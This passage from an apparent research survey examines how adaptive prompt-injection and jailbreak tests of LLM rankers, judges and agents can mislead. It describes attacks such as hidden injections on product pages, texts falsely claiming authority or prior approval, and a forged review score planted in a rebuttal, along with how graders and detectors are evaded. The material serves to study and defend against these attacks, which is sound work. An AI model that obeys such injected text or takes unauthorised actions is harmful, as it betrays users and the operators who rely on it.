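Most tests alter only one document, but if a trick works for one seller, competitors will copy it. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) made web pages for fictitious cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between them and real ones. A hidden prompt injection raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34% to 59%, about the rate for cameras from established brands.

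The next experiment used four competing pages and increased the number that attacked. Each seller was recommended more often when it attacked than when it stayed honest, whatever the others did. But when all four attacked, they all did worse than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, running in Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when its input contained several injections. A test with one attacker would miss this damage and overestimate what sellers gain once many of them attack.

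The same applies to ordinary rewriting. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of documents that used a given rewriting method and found that the gain shrank as that share grew. Sellers may still feel forced to rewrite their pages. In *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), unedited pages had an average visibility score of 18.0 and pages polished for fluency averaged 20.8, across adoption rates from 0% to 80%. The score is based on how much of the answer draws on a page and how early it does so.

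The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends testing with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of documents altered, and measuring the effect on unaltered documents.

Reducing an attack's success rate may not change how sellers behave. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models sellers as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each weighs a quick gain from attacking against later losses if others retaliate. In this model, capping the success rate does little to reduce the incentive to attack, possibly because a cap lowers both the immediate gain and the losses from retaliation.

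### Slow and noisy feedback

A researcher can query a ranker thousands of times in an afternoon, but a seller may have to wait for a search engine to reread the page after every change. The tree search ranks each version of a text twice, so its 74 ranker calls cover about 37 versions. At one version a day, that would take more than five weeks. A test with instant feedback could therefore overestimate what such a seller can do.

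Sellers can avoid the wait by practising on another model. Nimase and colleagues used tree search to develop texts on Llama 3.1 8B. These texts kept most or all of their average gain on two other open models and about half on GPT-4o-mini. A seller could also collect some of the target's rankings and train a copy to imitate them, as another version of CORE does.

The feedback is also noisy, because a model may give different recommendations each time and its rankings depend on the order of the pages. Suppose each of 20 texts puts a product first in 30% of answers. If the search checks each text twice, each has a 9% chance of putting the product first both times, and there is an 85% chance that at least one of the 20 will. The search would keep that text even though it is no better than the rest. A tester has to score the chosen text again on fresh answers, with the pages in different orders,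 or the attack will look stronger than it is.

### Marketing or manipulation?

A hidden command is clearly manipulation, but many texts that raise an item's rank contain no command. *SCI-Defense* (2026) gives an example that moved a hose from tenth place to first by arguing for it rather than describing it. Sellers are allowed to argue for their products, and a ranker should reward a page for adding useful information.

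Such texts are hard to detect. In the shopping-system study by Yin and colleagues, the detector PromptGuard had an F1 score of 96% on the fixed injection but close to zero on the CORE and tree-search texts. After the researchers trained it on examples of all seven attacks, its average F1 rose to 97% in tests where half the pages contained attacks. When about one page in ten did, 29% of its alarms were false. The researchers didn't let the attackers revise their texts to get past the retrained detector, so the 97% is also a fixed-test result.

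Nimase and colleagues also tested ordinary rewriting, such as adding statistics, adding quotations, or adopting a more authoritative tone. The six most effective styles produced average rank gains of 0.08 to 0.125, more than any gradient attack. A language-model judge, set to flag 6% of unedited pages, flagged only 10% of the pages rewritten in an authoritative tone.

Puerto and colleagues had found that most such rewriting had little effect in most subject areas, and that a page's position in the search results mattered much more. The choice of ranker may explain part of the disagreement. In *GEO-Bench*, a rewrite that combined all the styles gained 0.279 on Mistral 7B but only 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini.

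It is unclear whether these gains are deserved. In *GEO-Bench*, added quotations raised a page's rank with all four language models but lowered it with a cross-encoder, an older kind of ranker that scores how well each page matches the query. That suggests the quotations made the pages more persuasive without making them more relevant. But the cross-encoder makes mistakes too, and the study included no human judgments of which version of a page was more useful to a shopper.

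## How can an adaptive test mislead?

An adaptive test can make an evaluator look stronger or weaker than it is. If the search fails, the ASR is low because the test did not attack the evaluator properly. The ASR can be too high if an edit improves the essay or if the grader that counts successes makes a mistake.

### Searches that learn nothing

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, trained AI agents to behave as if injected text weren't there. On Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, the training cut the attack success rate of AgentDojo's fixed injections from 39.5% to 1.0%. The researchers then tried PISmith, an adaptive attack that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith never earned any reward.

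When every attempt scores zero, reinforcement learning has no reward to learn from, so the attacker ends the run as weak as it began. Such a run could be mistaken for evidence of excellent robustness. Dhouib and colleagues left these runs out of their results, limited their claims to static attacks and called adaptive robustness an open question.

A run of zeros doesn't show that the first attempts had no chance of success. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance, 1,000 attempts will all fail 37% of the time, yet a single success might be enough for the attacker to start learning. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they attacked Data Sentinel. Their attacker scored badly at first, found a few texts that partly worked about midway through training, and then improved quickly, so stopping the test early would have made the defence look strong.

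Published adaptive attacks can fail this way when someone else runs them. Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks, including PISmith, on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Fixed template | Best of four earlier adaptive attacks | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 5.1% | 7.7% |

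A tester who used only the earlier adaptive attacks would conclude that DataFilter resists adaptive attackers better than fixed ones, but AutoDojo's result shows the opposite. The comparison puts the earlier attacks at a disadvantage, because each was limited to the number of agent queries AutoDojo makes in six rounds, and two of them have to train an attacker model first. PISmith did as well as AutoDojo against ROPE, so it can work in some settings.

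### Adaptive scores below static ones

AutoDojo also did worse than the fixed template in some cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, its ASR was 34.7%, compared with 50.4% for the template. Ma and colleagues give two reasons. The template is a blunt command, which works better than the subtler texts produced by the search when nothing blocks it. The researchers had also barred the search from reusing old injections, including the template, to measure what newly written attacks add.

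A real attacker would keep the template wherever it works. To account for this, a tester can take the result of whichever attack did better on each target, and then average over the targets. The two averages above only give a range for this combined rate, from 50.4% if the new texts never beat the template on any target to 85.1% if the two never succeeded on the same target. A tester therefore needs the results for each target, and should run the chosen attacks again, because picking the better of two noisy results exaggerates the rate.

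### Edits that change the correct answer

A search that can freely rewrite an essay may improve it by accident, so a tester has to check that the edits don't change the answer.

In JevAdvBench, this check lowered one attack's ASR on the typed decision model Jev from 38.4% to 8.3%. The attack is meant to add wrong options that differ from a correct one in a single detail, but many of the added options were also correct. For instance, if the right option is "the daily limit on cards", the added option "how many cards a customer can make per day" means the same thing, so a model that picks it hasn't made a mistake. The check kept only 67 of the 357 edits.

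The review removed more than half of the edits that add irrelevant background too, because the background often contained facts that bore on the question. Across all twelve kinds of edit, 5,586 of 7,802 survived. Hu and colleagues checked them in three stages:

1. A language model voted three times on whether the original answer was still correct.
2. Every edit that had fooled any of the tested models went through a second check under stricter criteria.
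3. Because the stricter check rejected too many edits, a model from another company had to confirm each removal at that stage.

It makes sense to check successful edits most carefully, because an invalid edit inflates the attack success rate (ASR) only if it fools a model. Invalid edits that fooled no model may remain in the total, where they slightly lower the ASR.

However, all the reviewers were language models, and the one that voted in the first stage had also written most of the edits. A persuasive but flawed argument could mislead the reviewer as well as the target. The reviewer would then wrongly conclude that the correct answer had changed and discard an attack that had actually worked.

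The reference answers can be wrong too. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer was the one Jev gave consistently in ten runs. A panel of three language-model agents agreed with nearly all of these answers, and the researchers corrected five that proved wrong. If any are still wrong, an edit that moves Jev to the right answer counts as a successful attack.

### Verdicts that were wrong or unstable already

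Excluding items that the evaluator gets wrong without an attack can greatly change the ASR. CLM, one of the open models in JevAdvBench, answered 51.3% of questions correctly without an attack and 37.0% under attack. Counting every wrong answer under attack as a success would give an ASR of 63.0%, while the ASR among questions it had answered correctly without an attack was 34.5%.

Testing only the items an evaluator judged correctly before the attack makes it harder to compare evaluators, because each is tested on a different set. A poor evaluator may be left with only the easy items, on which its verdicts could be harder to flip. Its accuracy under attack, measured on all the items, shows how often it would be right in use.

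The opposite problem arises when an attack can't succeed for an unrelated reason. In some of AgentDojo's tasks, the attacker tries to steal secret text. The Protect AI detector sometimes mistook the secret itself for an attack and deleted it, so even a perfect injection would have failed. Nasr and colleagues excluded those tasks when they tested the detector. Including those tasks would have made the detector look more robust.

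Verdicts can also change by chance. Suppose an essay deserves 5.8, the pass mark is 6, and the judge's marks have a standard deviation of 0.3. The unchanged essay passes about 25% of the time, so it has a 94% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. A search that tries ten useless edits would have the same chance of getting a pass, which would look like a successful attack.

The noise floor is how often the verdict changes when the same input is sent again with no attack. For Jev it was very low. On questions that had passed an initial check, only 4 of 2,388 calls without an attack gave a wrong answer, or 0.17%. Even this could matter in a long search. If every question had the same 0.17% chance of a wrong answer on each call, 15% of unedited questions would get at least one wrong answer in 96 calls, and 82% would in 1,024, the budget for the misspelling attack. (The mistakes probably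 cluster on a few borderline questions, which would make the real figures lower.)

After the search, Hu and colleagues therefore sent each final edit to Jev three more times and counted a success only if at least two of the new answers were wrong. With a noisier evaluator, a tester could also submit each unedited item as many times as the attack is allowed to submit edits. The edits didn't cause any passes this produces, though these passes are still a weakness if students can resubmit.

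### Models that grade attacks on other models

Researchers often use the same language model to guide an attack on a chatbot and to grade whether the attack succeeded. This makes the test circular, because the attacker searches for replies that the grader classifies as harmful, and those same classifications then count as success.

*ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents a jailbreaking attack that runs over long conversations, uses one grader for both jobs. To choose it, the researchers compared three candidates with the labels that two doctoral students in cybersecurity had agreed on for 300 conversations. The F1 scores were 86%, 66% and 62%, so another choice of grader could have changed the results considerably. The researchers picked the best one and estimated that it calls 12% of harmless conversations harmful and misses 15% of harmful ones.

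If p is the true ASR, α the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses, the grader will report

q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = 0.12 + 0.73p

An attack that never works would appear to succeed 12% of the time, and one that works 90% of the time would appear to succeed 78% of the time. The researchers estimate an error of about 2.5 percentage points. By this formula, the error is that small only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. Solving for p gives a correction:

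p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β)

Correcting for the grader's errors would lower a reported success rate of 30% to about 25%. But the correction assumes that the error rates stay the same, and an attack guided by the grader will tend to find conversations the grader gets wrong. More attempts also mean more false alarms. With a 12% chance of a false alarm per conversation, ten harmless conversations would produce at least one "success" 72% of the time.

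### Counting harm with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how large these errors can be. The researchers ran five attacks on four open chatbots and had an automatic grader, StrongREJECT, check the replies. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that StrongREJECT had called harmful. They agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

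The researchers then tested four other graders on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies from this set. On average, the graders did only slightly better than a coin flip. Changing the threshold for "harmful" wouldn't have helped much. For replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a grader called JailJudge scored a harmful reply above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. The rate was lowest for an attack that had used a grader's scores as feedback.

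These figures don't describe graders' accuracy on ordinary replies, because the researchers labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. That left out plain refusals, which make up most replies to harmful requests and are easy for graders to recognise, so an unusually large share of the set is hard to grade. The flagged replies still determine an ASR, because a tester counts what the grader flags.

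The grader's errors can change which attack looks best. One of the five attacks makes random changes to the letters of a request and tries up to 10,000 times, which gives the grader many chances to wrongly flag a harmless reply. In one comparison, this attack had the highest ASR by the grader's count but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the grader's precision (the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful). This correction ignores harmful replies that the grader missed, so it can lower the ASR too much. The researchers also suggest collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is actually harmful.

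They also checked whether replies became more harmful as an attack progressed. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat, and the graders' scores didn't rise consistently either. The researchers suspect that the searches exploit quirks of the graders. A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that they kept only flagged replies, which removed most refusals from the start. A search that turned many refusals into harmful replies would then hardly change the average. The searches may therefore still make harmful replies more frequent, even though late successes are no more harmful than early ones.

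Asking several graders doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One grader was right on 54% of replies overall, but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. On some requests, the graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, so a committee would report those errors with high confidence.

### When style hides a successful attack

Graders also miss successful attacks, which makes the system under test look safer than it is. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels matched the old ones in at least 99% of cases for every style, so the rewriting hardly changed how harmful the replies were.

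In a test with only 50 harmful replies, HarmBench's classifier missed 6 (12%) in their original form and 18 (36%) when they were written as stories. Llama Guard missed no more stories than originals but raised more false alarms. Bullet points made all four graders in the study slightly more accurate. These effects could make an attack that asks for a story seem less effective than it is. They could also make a defence that happens to change a chatbot's style seem to work when it has only caused the grader to miss more harmful replies.

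Harmless text around a reply had a much larger effect. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four, missing 2% of harmful replies, but it missed all of them when Eiras and colleagues placed a harmless answer before and after each reply. HarmBench's classifier withstood this, as it had most of the short additions Gao tried. But when Eiras and colleagues lengthened the harmless text after the reply, it missed 94% of harmful replies. Gao recommends that anyone reporting an attack success rate (ASR) also attack the grader and report its precision and recall on human-labelled replies.

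### Attackers that game the score

The score that guides a search is never quite the same as the attacker's goal, and a strong search will exploit the difference.

Nasr and colleagues got a misleading score when they attacked a model trained with StruQ. The attacker tried to make the model write a certain phrase instead of doing the user's task. The score measured how likely the model was to produce the phrase, and the attacker could choose both the phrase and the text around it. The attacker soon learned to repeat the same string many times. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so the score was high, but it was almost no evidence of whether StruQ resists injected instructions.

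The researchers noticed because they read the attacks. They recommend using a score that closely matches real success and watching the attacker's behavior as well as the numbers. Their contest for human attackers had a similar problem, because the automatic check was sometimes wrong and people had to settle appeals. Contestants had good reason to appeal a wrongly recorded failure but little reason to report an unearned success.

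### Checking failures and successes

If the school's search fails on every essay, the school can run the same search on a target with a known weakness, as in tests of image classifiers. The target could be a judge whose instructions secretly award an extra point for every quotation. If the search can't find that weakness, its failure on the real judge is weak evidence that the judge is robust. The school should also try its fixed attacks and restart the search several times. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and its results varied a lot between runs, so several short runs may reveal more than a single long run.

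The marks during the search also help explain why an attack failed. If they never move, the search may have had nothing to learn from, as with PISmith. If they climb from 3 to 5.5 and stop, the search was working, and the judge may really have resisted it.

Suppose the search gets 60 of the 180 failing essays to pass, for a reported ASR of 33%. The school submits each of the 60 edited essays three more times, and 45 pass at least twice. Teachers then mark these 45 without knowing they were edited, and decide that 9 now deserve to pass. They also read a third of the other 135 edited essays and find 2 that deserve to pass, which suggests about 6 among the 135. That leaves 36 successes among about 165 essays that still deserve to fail, an ASR of 22%.

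Finally, the school submits all 180 original essays as many times as the search submitted edits. Any essay that passes gets the same three extra tries. If 4 of the 180 essays pass at least twice, chance alone accounts for about 2 of the 22 percentage points.

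## How strong an attacker should a test assume?

An adaptive test measures robustness against one particular attacker, and the result changes if that attacker gets more information or more tries. Researchers disagree about how much of each to allow. Some build the strongest attacker they can, while others argue that a school choosing an AI judge, for example, needs to know what its own students could do.

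### The worst case and the likely case

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) tested StruQ and SecAlign (the predecessor of MetaSecAlign) against a worst-case attacker who has the model's weights and can see everything else in its input. They call this assumption "often unrealistic", but chose it because it allows the strongest attack.

SecAlign's designers had made the same assumption and measured an attack success rate (ASR) near zero, using a gradient search for tokens that made the attacker's desired output more likely. Pandya and colleagues instead searched for tokens that shifted the model's attention (the internal weights that set how much each token influences the others) towards the attacker's instruction. Their attack succeeded 75% of the time on one SecAlign model and 57% on another.

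The main argument for assuming a strong attacker is that the obstacles facing a weaker one tend to disappear. A judge's instructions can leak, computation gets cheaper, and others can quickly copy an attack that took a specialist weeks to find.

The argument against assuming a strong attacker is that many deployed evaluators limit queries, hide their instructions and watch for abuse. If every judge on the market fails 95% of the time against an attacker with unlimited queries, that result won't help a school choose between them. Damianakis and Psounis give their AutoPI attack hundreds of tries and knowledge of the user's task. They accept that real attackers rarely know so much, and that each failed attempt risks getting them caught. They don't present their success rates as estimates of real-world risk.

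Detection can matter more than the number of tries. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker banned with probability q. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 0.2% and q = 1%, the attacker's chance of success is 17%, even with unlimited time. Opening ten accounts raises it to 84%, so whether the school can rely on bans depends on how hard it is to get a new account.

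Defenders of worst-case testing can also reply that testers learn little about an evaluator when a weak attacker fails to fool it. But the attackers used in worst-case tests have limits too. When Pandya and colleagues let the attacker insert 35 tokens instead of 20, success rates tended to rise, reaching 80% in some cases. A "worst case" is therefore only the worst that the tester could find within some budget, and both sides have to choose that budget.

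### Success against budget

A tester can avoid settling on one budget by showing the ASR at many. Suppose the school compares two judges and gets these results:

| Tries per essay | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8% |
| 10 | 7% | 15% |
| 100 | 40% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 24% |

Judge A is safer if students get one try and can't practise, while Judge B is safer if they can query the judge at home. Supporters of worst-case testing can use the bottom row, and a school that can enforce a limit on students' access to the judge can use a higher one.

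Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) across a range of budgets takes little more work than measuring it at one. The tester runs each search up to the largest budget, records which try first succeeded, and calculates the ASR at every smaller budget from the same data. The same method works for random restarts if the tester records which restart succeeded.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, used this method in a benchmark presented at ICML. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models in 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker saw every reply and could revise its text for up to 15 rounds, but the defender started afresh each time. Counting only the first round, the ASR was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and it was still rising. (In their conference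 abstract, Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Repetition alone could produce much of this rise, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. To test for this, Jain and colleagues compared two attackers on three scenarios, both limited to 15 tries. The attacker that could read its earlier tries and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while the one that couldn't won none. Feedback therefore accounted for the difference, at least in those scenarios.

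When the defender had access to earlier rounds, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31%. This supports the view that a service can protect itself by linking attempts by the same person. A judge that scores each essay separately doesn't have this protection.

Two of the 21 scenarios involve evaluators. In one, the attacker tries to get a high audit score for a vendor. In the other, the model decides whether to accept a paper. In one contest of this second scenario, Gemini believed a forged change to a reviewer's score that the attacker had put in the author's rebuttal. When the scenario was repeated on a larger scale, attackers succeeded in 26 of 60 contests against Gemini, one of 60 against GPT-5.4 and none against Opus. Opus did worst at keeping a password secret, so a conference couldn't infer from its lower overall ASR that it was the safer reviewer.

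An added paragraph told the models to prefer the main task material over later additions that contradicted it. This reduced successful attacks from 13 of 45 to none on the paper scenario and from 6 of 45 to one on the vendor scenario.

Damianakis and Psounis give a real example of two curves that start close together and then separate. Their search began with AgentDojo's fixed template, which succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios on the open model Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5. After up to 601 tries at rewriting the template, the success rate rose to 68.2% on Qwen but only to 6.2% on Haiku, an increase from four scenarios to six out of 97. A test with one try per scenario would have missed most of the difference between the models.

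A comparison of attackers depends on whether their budgets are measured in tries or in computing time. One try by PIMiner, an attack that builds a library of strategies in advance, used about 14 seconds of GPU time, compared with 0.6 seconds for AutoPI. Damianakis and Psounis therefore gave the attackers equal computing budgets, which included any training. That measure suits a developer who can run a leaderboard entry through a judge at home. A seller who can change a web page only once a day is limited by the number of tries far more than by GPU time.

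A test can also underestimate an attacker who gets only one try if it judges that attacker by the first round of a longer search. The first text in a 15-round search may be a probe, while an attacker with a single chance would prepare carefully and send their best text.

### Attackers trained in advance

An attacker can do that preparation on other models. The reinforcement-learning attack PISmith often learned nothing because every early attempt failed. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training the attacker on a series of increasingly robust targets. The attacker, a small model with 4 billion parameters, trained first against GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna, then GPT-5.6-Terra. By the time it moved to each new target, it could already succeed occasionally, so it had some successes to learn from.

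An attacker trained directly against GPT-5.6-Terra had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on the AgentDyn benchmark. An attacker trained in three stages succeeded in 18.3% of single tries, and within ten tries in 45.0% of cases. The choice of stages strongly affected the results. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, an attacker that started training against GPT-5-nano succeeded within ten tries in 87.5% of cases, compared with 1.4% for one that started against the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

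Yin, Jin and colleagues then tried the finished attacker on six models that it had never trained against:

| Target | Fixed template | Trained attacker, one try | Trained attacker, within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
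| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |

A fixed test would have given five of these models a perfect score. The results also weaken the argument from limited queries. More than a fifth of the attacker's first tries against GPT-6-Luna succeeded without any earlier queries to the model, although the attacker did know the user's task and the material the agent would read. SecOPD, a defence designed to resist adaptive injections, didn't stop this attacker.

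Training doesn't always transfer, however. When Damianakis and Psounis ran the released attacker on Claude Haiku 5.5, it broke five of 97 scenarios within 100 tries, while the fixed template had broken four in a single try. Similarly, when Jain and colleagues replayed the texts from 62 successful contests, the texts worked again in 67% of trials on the original target but in only 12% on the other models. Texts that had worked on GPT-5.4 usually worked on Gemini too (26 of 36 trials), but texts that had worked on Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4 (6 of 114).

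So a limit on queries protects some models much better than others. A tester can measure how well it protects a given model by including an attacker trained against other models and reporting how often its first attempt succeeds.

### What people can do

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest that falls between the two extremes. Its 839 participants wrote emails meant to make an AI assistant send an unauthorised message. They knew which defences were running and roughly how those worked, but they didn't know the system's instructions or the exact names of its tools, and they couldn't read the assistant's replies. After each submission, they learned which steps had worked, such as getting past the detector, and there was no penalty for failing.

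In the main phase, fewer than 1% of about 370,000 submissions succeeded, but the success rate per team was much higher. In the most demanding setup with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried to beat a text classifier eventually did so. The team success rate was 32% against a language-model judge that screened the emails and 17% against all the defences together.

Teams that succeeded had made an average of 89 failed submissions against the text classifier and 506 against the judge. These averages leave out teams that gave up, and a few very persistent teams probably raised them, since the standard deviation for the judge was 948. Still, the judge did better on both measures. Anyone who assumed unlimited tries would record both detectors as broken and miss a difference in effort that might deter many real attackers.

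Abdelnabi and colleagues strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, in which nobody beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini. They changed several defences at once, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

Companies now train models to carry out attacks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, OpenAI's attacker GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people did better than the automated search. The results don't necessarily conflict, because that contest combined hundreds of people's efforts, and GPT-Red had training that the earlier search lacked.

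### The same attack thousands of times

Counting successful attacks can make an attacker look more thorough than it is. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, who developed a training system called PIPETTE. They ran PISmith and an older attack, RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

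The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The strongest attack against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, and the strongest against the other copy succeeded in 11 of 40. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence on its own, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried.

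They attribute this to the attacker reusing a trick once it works. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel et al., 2024) had already proposed rewarding an attacker for attacks unlike its earlier ones. Whether this works depends on how the tester measures the difference. PIPETTE sorts attacks by technique and gives an extra reward when a new technique works.

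A school could make the same mistake. If it trains its judge on thousands of essays that falsely claim the teacher's approval, the judge may still give full marks for a confident but flawed argument.

Damianakis and Psounis measure variety by sorting successful attacks into 34 techniques, such as claiming authority or switching language. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke about twice as many scenarios on Qwen as the version of AutoPI designed for variety, but it succeeded with only 21 techniques, while AutoPI succeeded with 31. More than 99% of the *Climbing the Hill* attacker's successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the same list of techniques to guide its search. When the researchers compared equal numbers of successes, AutoPI's lead over the next most varied attacker, PIMiner, shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4.

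A general search can miss a technique that works well. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which an adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 tries, but an attacker restricted to imitating new turns in the conversation broke it in 64%. The adaptive attacker's curve would have underestimated the risk at that budget, and testers could not have detected this from the curve alone.

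### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how often prompt injection attacks succeeded by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer's graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The same model could therefore look secure or insecure depending on the setting and the number of attempts allowed.

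Later cards still include fixed tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Damianakis and Psounis note that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from a public competition in their reports. If the Gray Swan benchmark is one of those tests, the Mythos 5 result comes from a static test. Damianakis and Psounis also quote the Claude Opus 5.5 card's warning that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". Another Anthropic card has separate sections on outside red-teaming, adaptive attackers in different settings, and a live bug bounty, which pays people to find attacks.

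*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. SecurityWeek reports that adaptation raised the attack success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. Google also varies what the attacker can see. In one attack described in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker can see the system's replies but not its probability scores.

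OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests, and gives this as a practical reason for training a stronger attacker. When every model scores close to 100%, a test can't show whether the next one is better.

A buyer still can't easily compare companies on these figures. One company may report a result after 200 tries and another after 150, but the two tests use different scenarios and different attackers, who get different feedback. The figures also mostly concern agents that browse, write code or use tools, so they don't show how well the same model would resist attacks when acting as a judge.

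### Four evaluators and their attackers

The right budget depends on where the evaluator is used. The numbers below are rough, and a particular service could differ.

| Evaluator | Tries on the real system | Feedback | Practice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer at a conference | One per submission, perhaps a few a year if the author resubmits | Reviews and a decision, weeks later | As much as the author likes, but on a guessed model and guessed instructions |
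| Public leaderboard with a known judge | Few official entries | A published score | Unlimited, on the same judge, at the cost of running it |
| Search ranker | About one a day for each page | The page's rank, which varies from query to query | On other rankers, or on a copy trained to imitate the real one |
| Judge used as a training reward | Thousands to millions of graded answers | A score for every answer | Not needed |

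For the conference, the most useful figure is the ASR on the first try, using texts that the tester developed on other models with a generous budget. The 15-round result for the paper-acceptance scenario would overstate what one author can do, because an author doesn't get 15 rebuttals. But authors copy one another, as they did with the hidden prompts of 2025. If 200 authors each use a text that works 5% of the time, the conference can expect ten wrongly favourable reviews, even though each individual author will probably fail.

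On the leaderboard, the worst case and the realistic case are nearly the same, because the developer can practise on the judge itself, using gradients if its weights are public. Limiting official entries doesn't help much, because the developer has finished searching before submitting the first one. The tester should look at the far end of the curve and check whether it has levelled off.

The middle of the curve matters most for the search ranker. At one try a day, 89 failures would take a seller about three months and 506 failures would take nearly 17 months, so a difference like the one between the two email detectors could determine whether an attack is worth attempting. But a seller with 100 pages can test 100 texts a day unless the search company notices that the pages belong to the same seller.

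An attacker gets the most feedback when it is a policy being trained on the judge's scores. Even the small training runs described earlier had 8,000 graded answers each, and some larger ones had more than a million. Hiding the judge's instructions offers little protection, because the policy learns from the scores and doesn't need to read the instructions.

Unlike a human attacker, the policy can learn only from answers that it happens to write. If none of them fools the judge, training has no successful trick to reinforce. Graded marks weaken this protection, because an answer that earns even an undeserved half mark gives training something to reinforce and build on.

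## What should a credible test protocol require?

A test with a suitable attacker and a large budget can still give misleading results. The tester also has to choose the items, decide what counts as a success, and check that the attack works. Several papers from 2026 contain parts of a protocol for these steps. The protocol proposed below combines those parts and fills some gaps.

### A protocol for agents and its first run

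*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for testing out-of-band defences such as Progent and CaMeL, which use ordinary code outside the model to decide what an agent may do. The attacker knows the defence's rules and has four methods: an automated search for texts that get past the rules, false claims about where a text came from, messages that persuade the user to approve a harmful action, and indirect leaks, such as those through error messages. The tester measures how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still does, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much extra computing the defence needs.

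The researchers also wrote down how they would interpret each result. An attack success rate near zero under a strong search would support confidence in these defences, while a high rate would mean that fixed tests had misled the field again.

The first run tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three of AgentDojo's task groups. The adaptive attack was a single hand-written text that presented the malicious action as already approved, to get the model that writes Progent's rules to allow it.

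| Tasks | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

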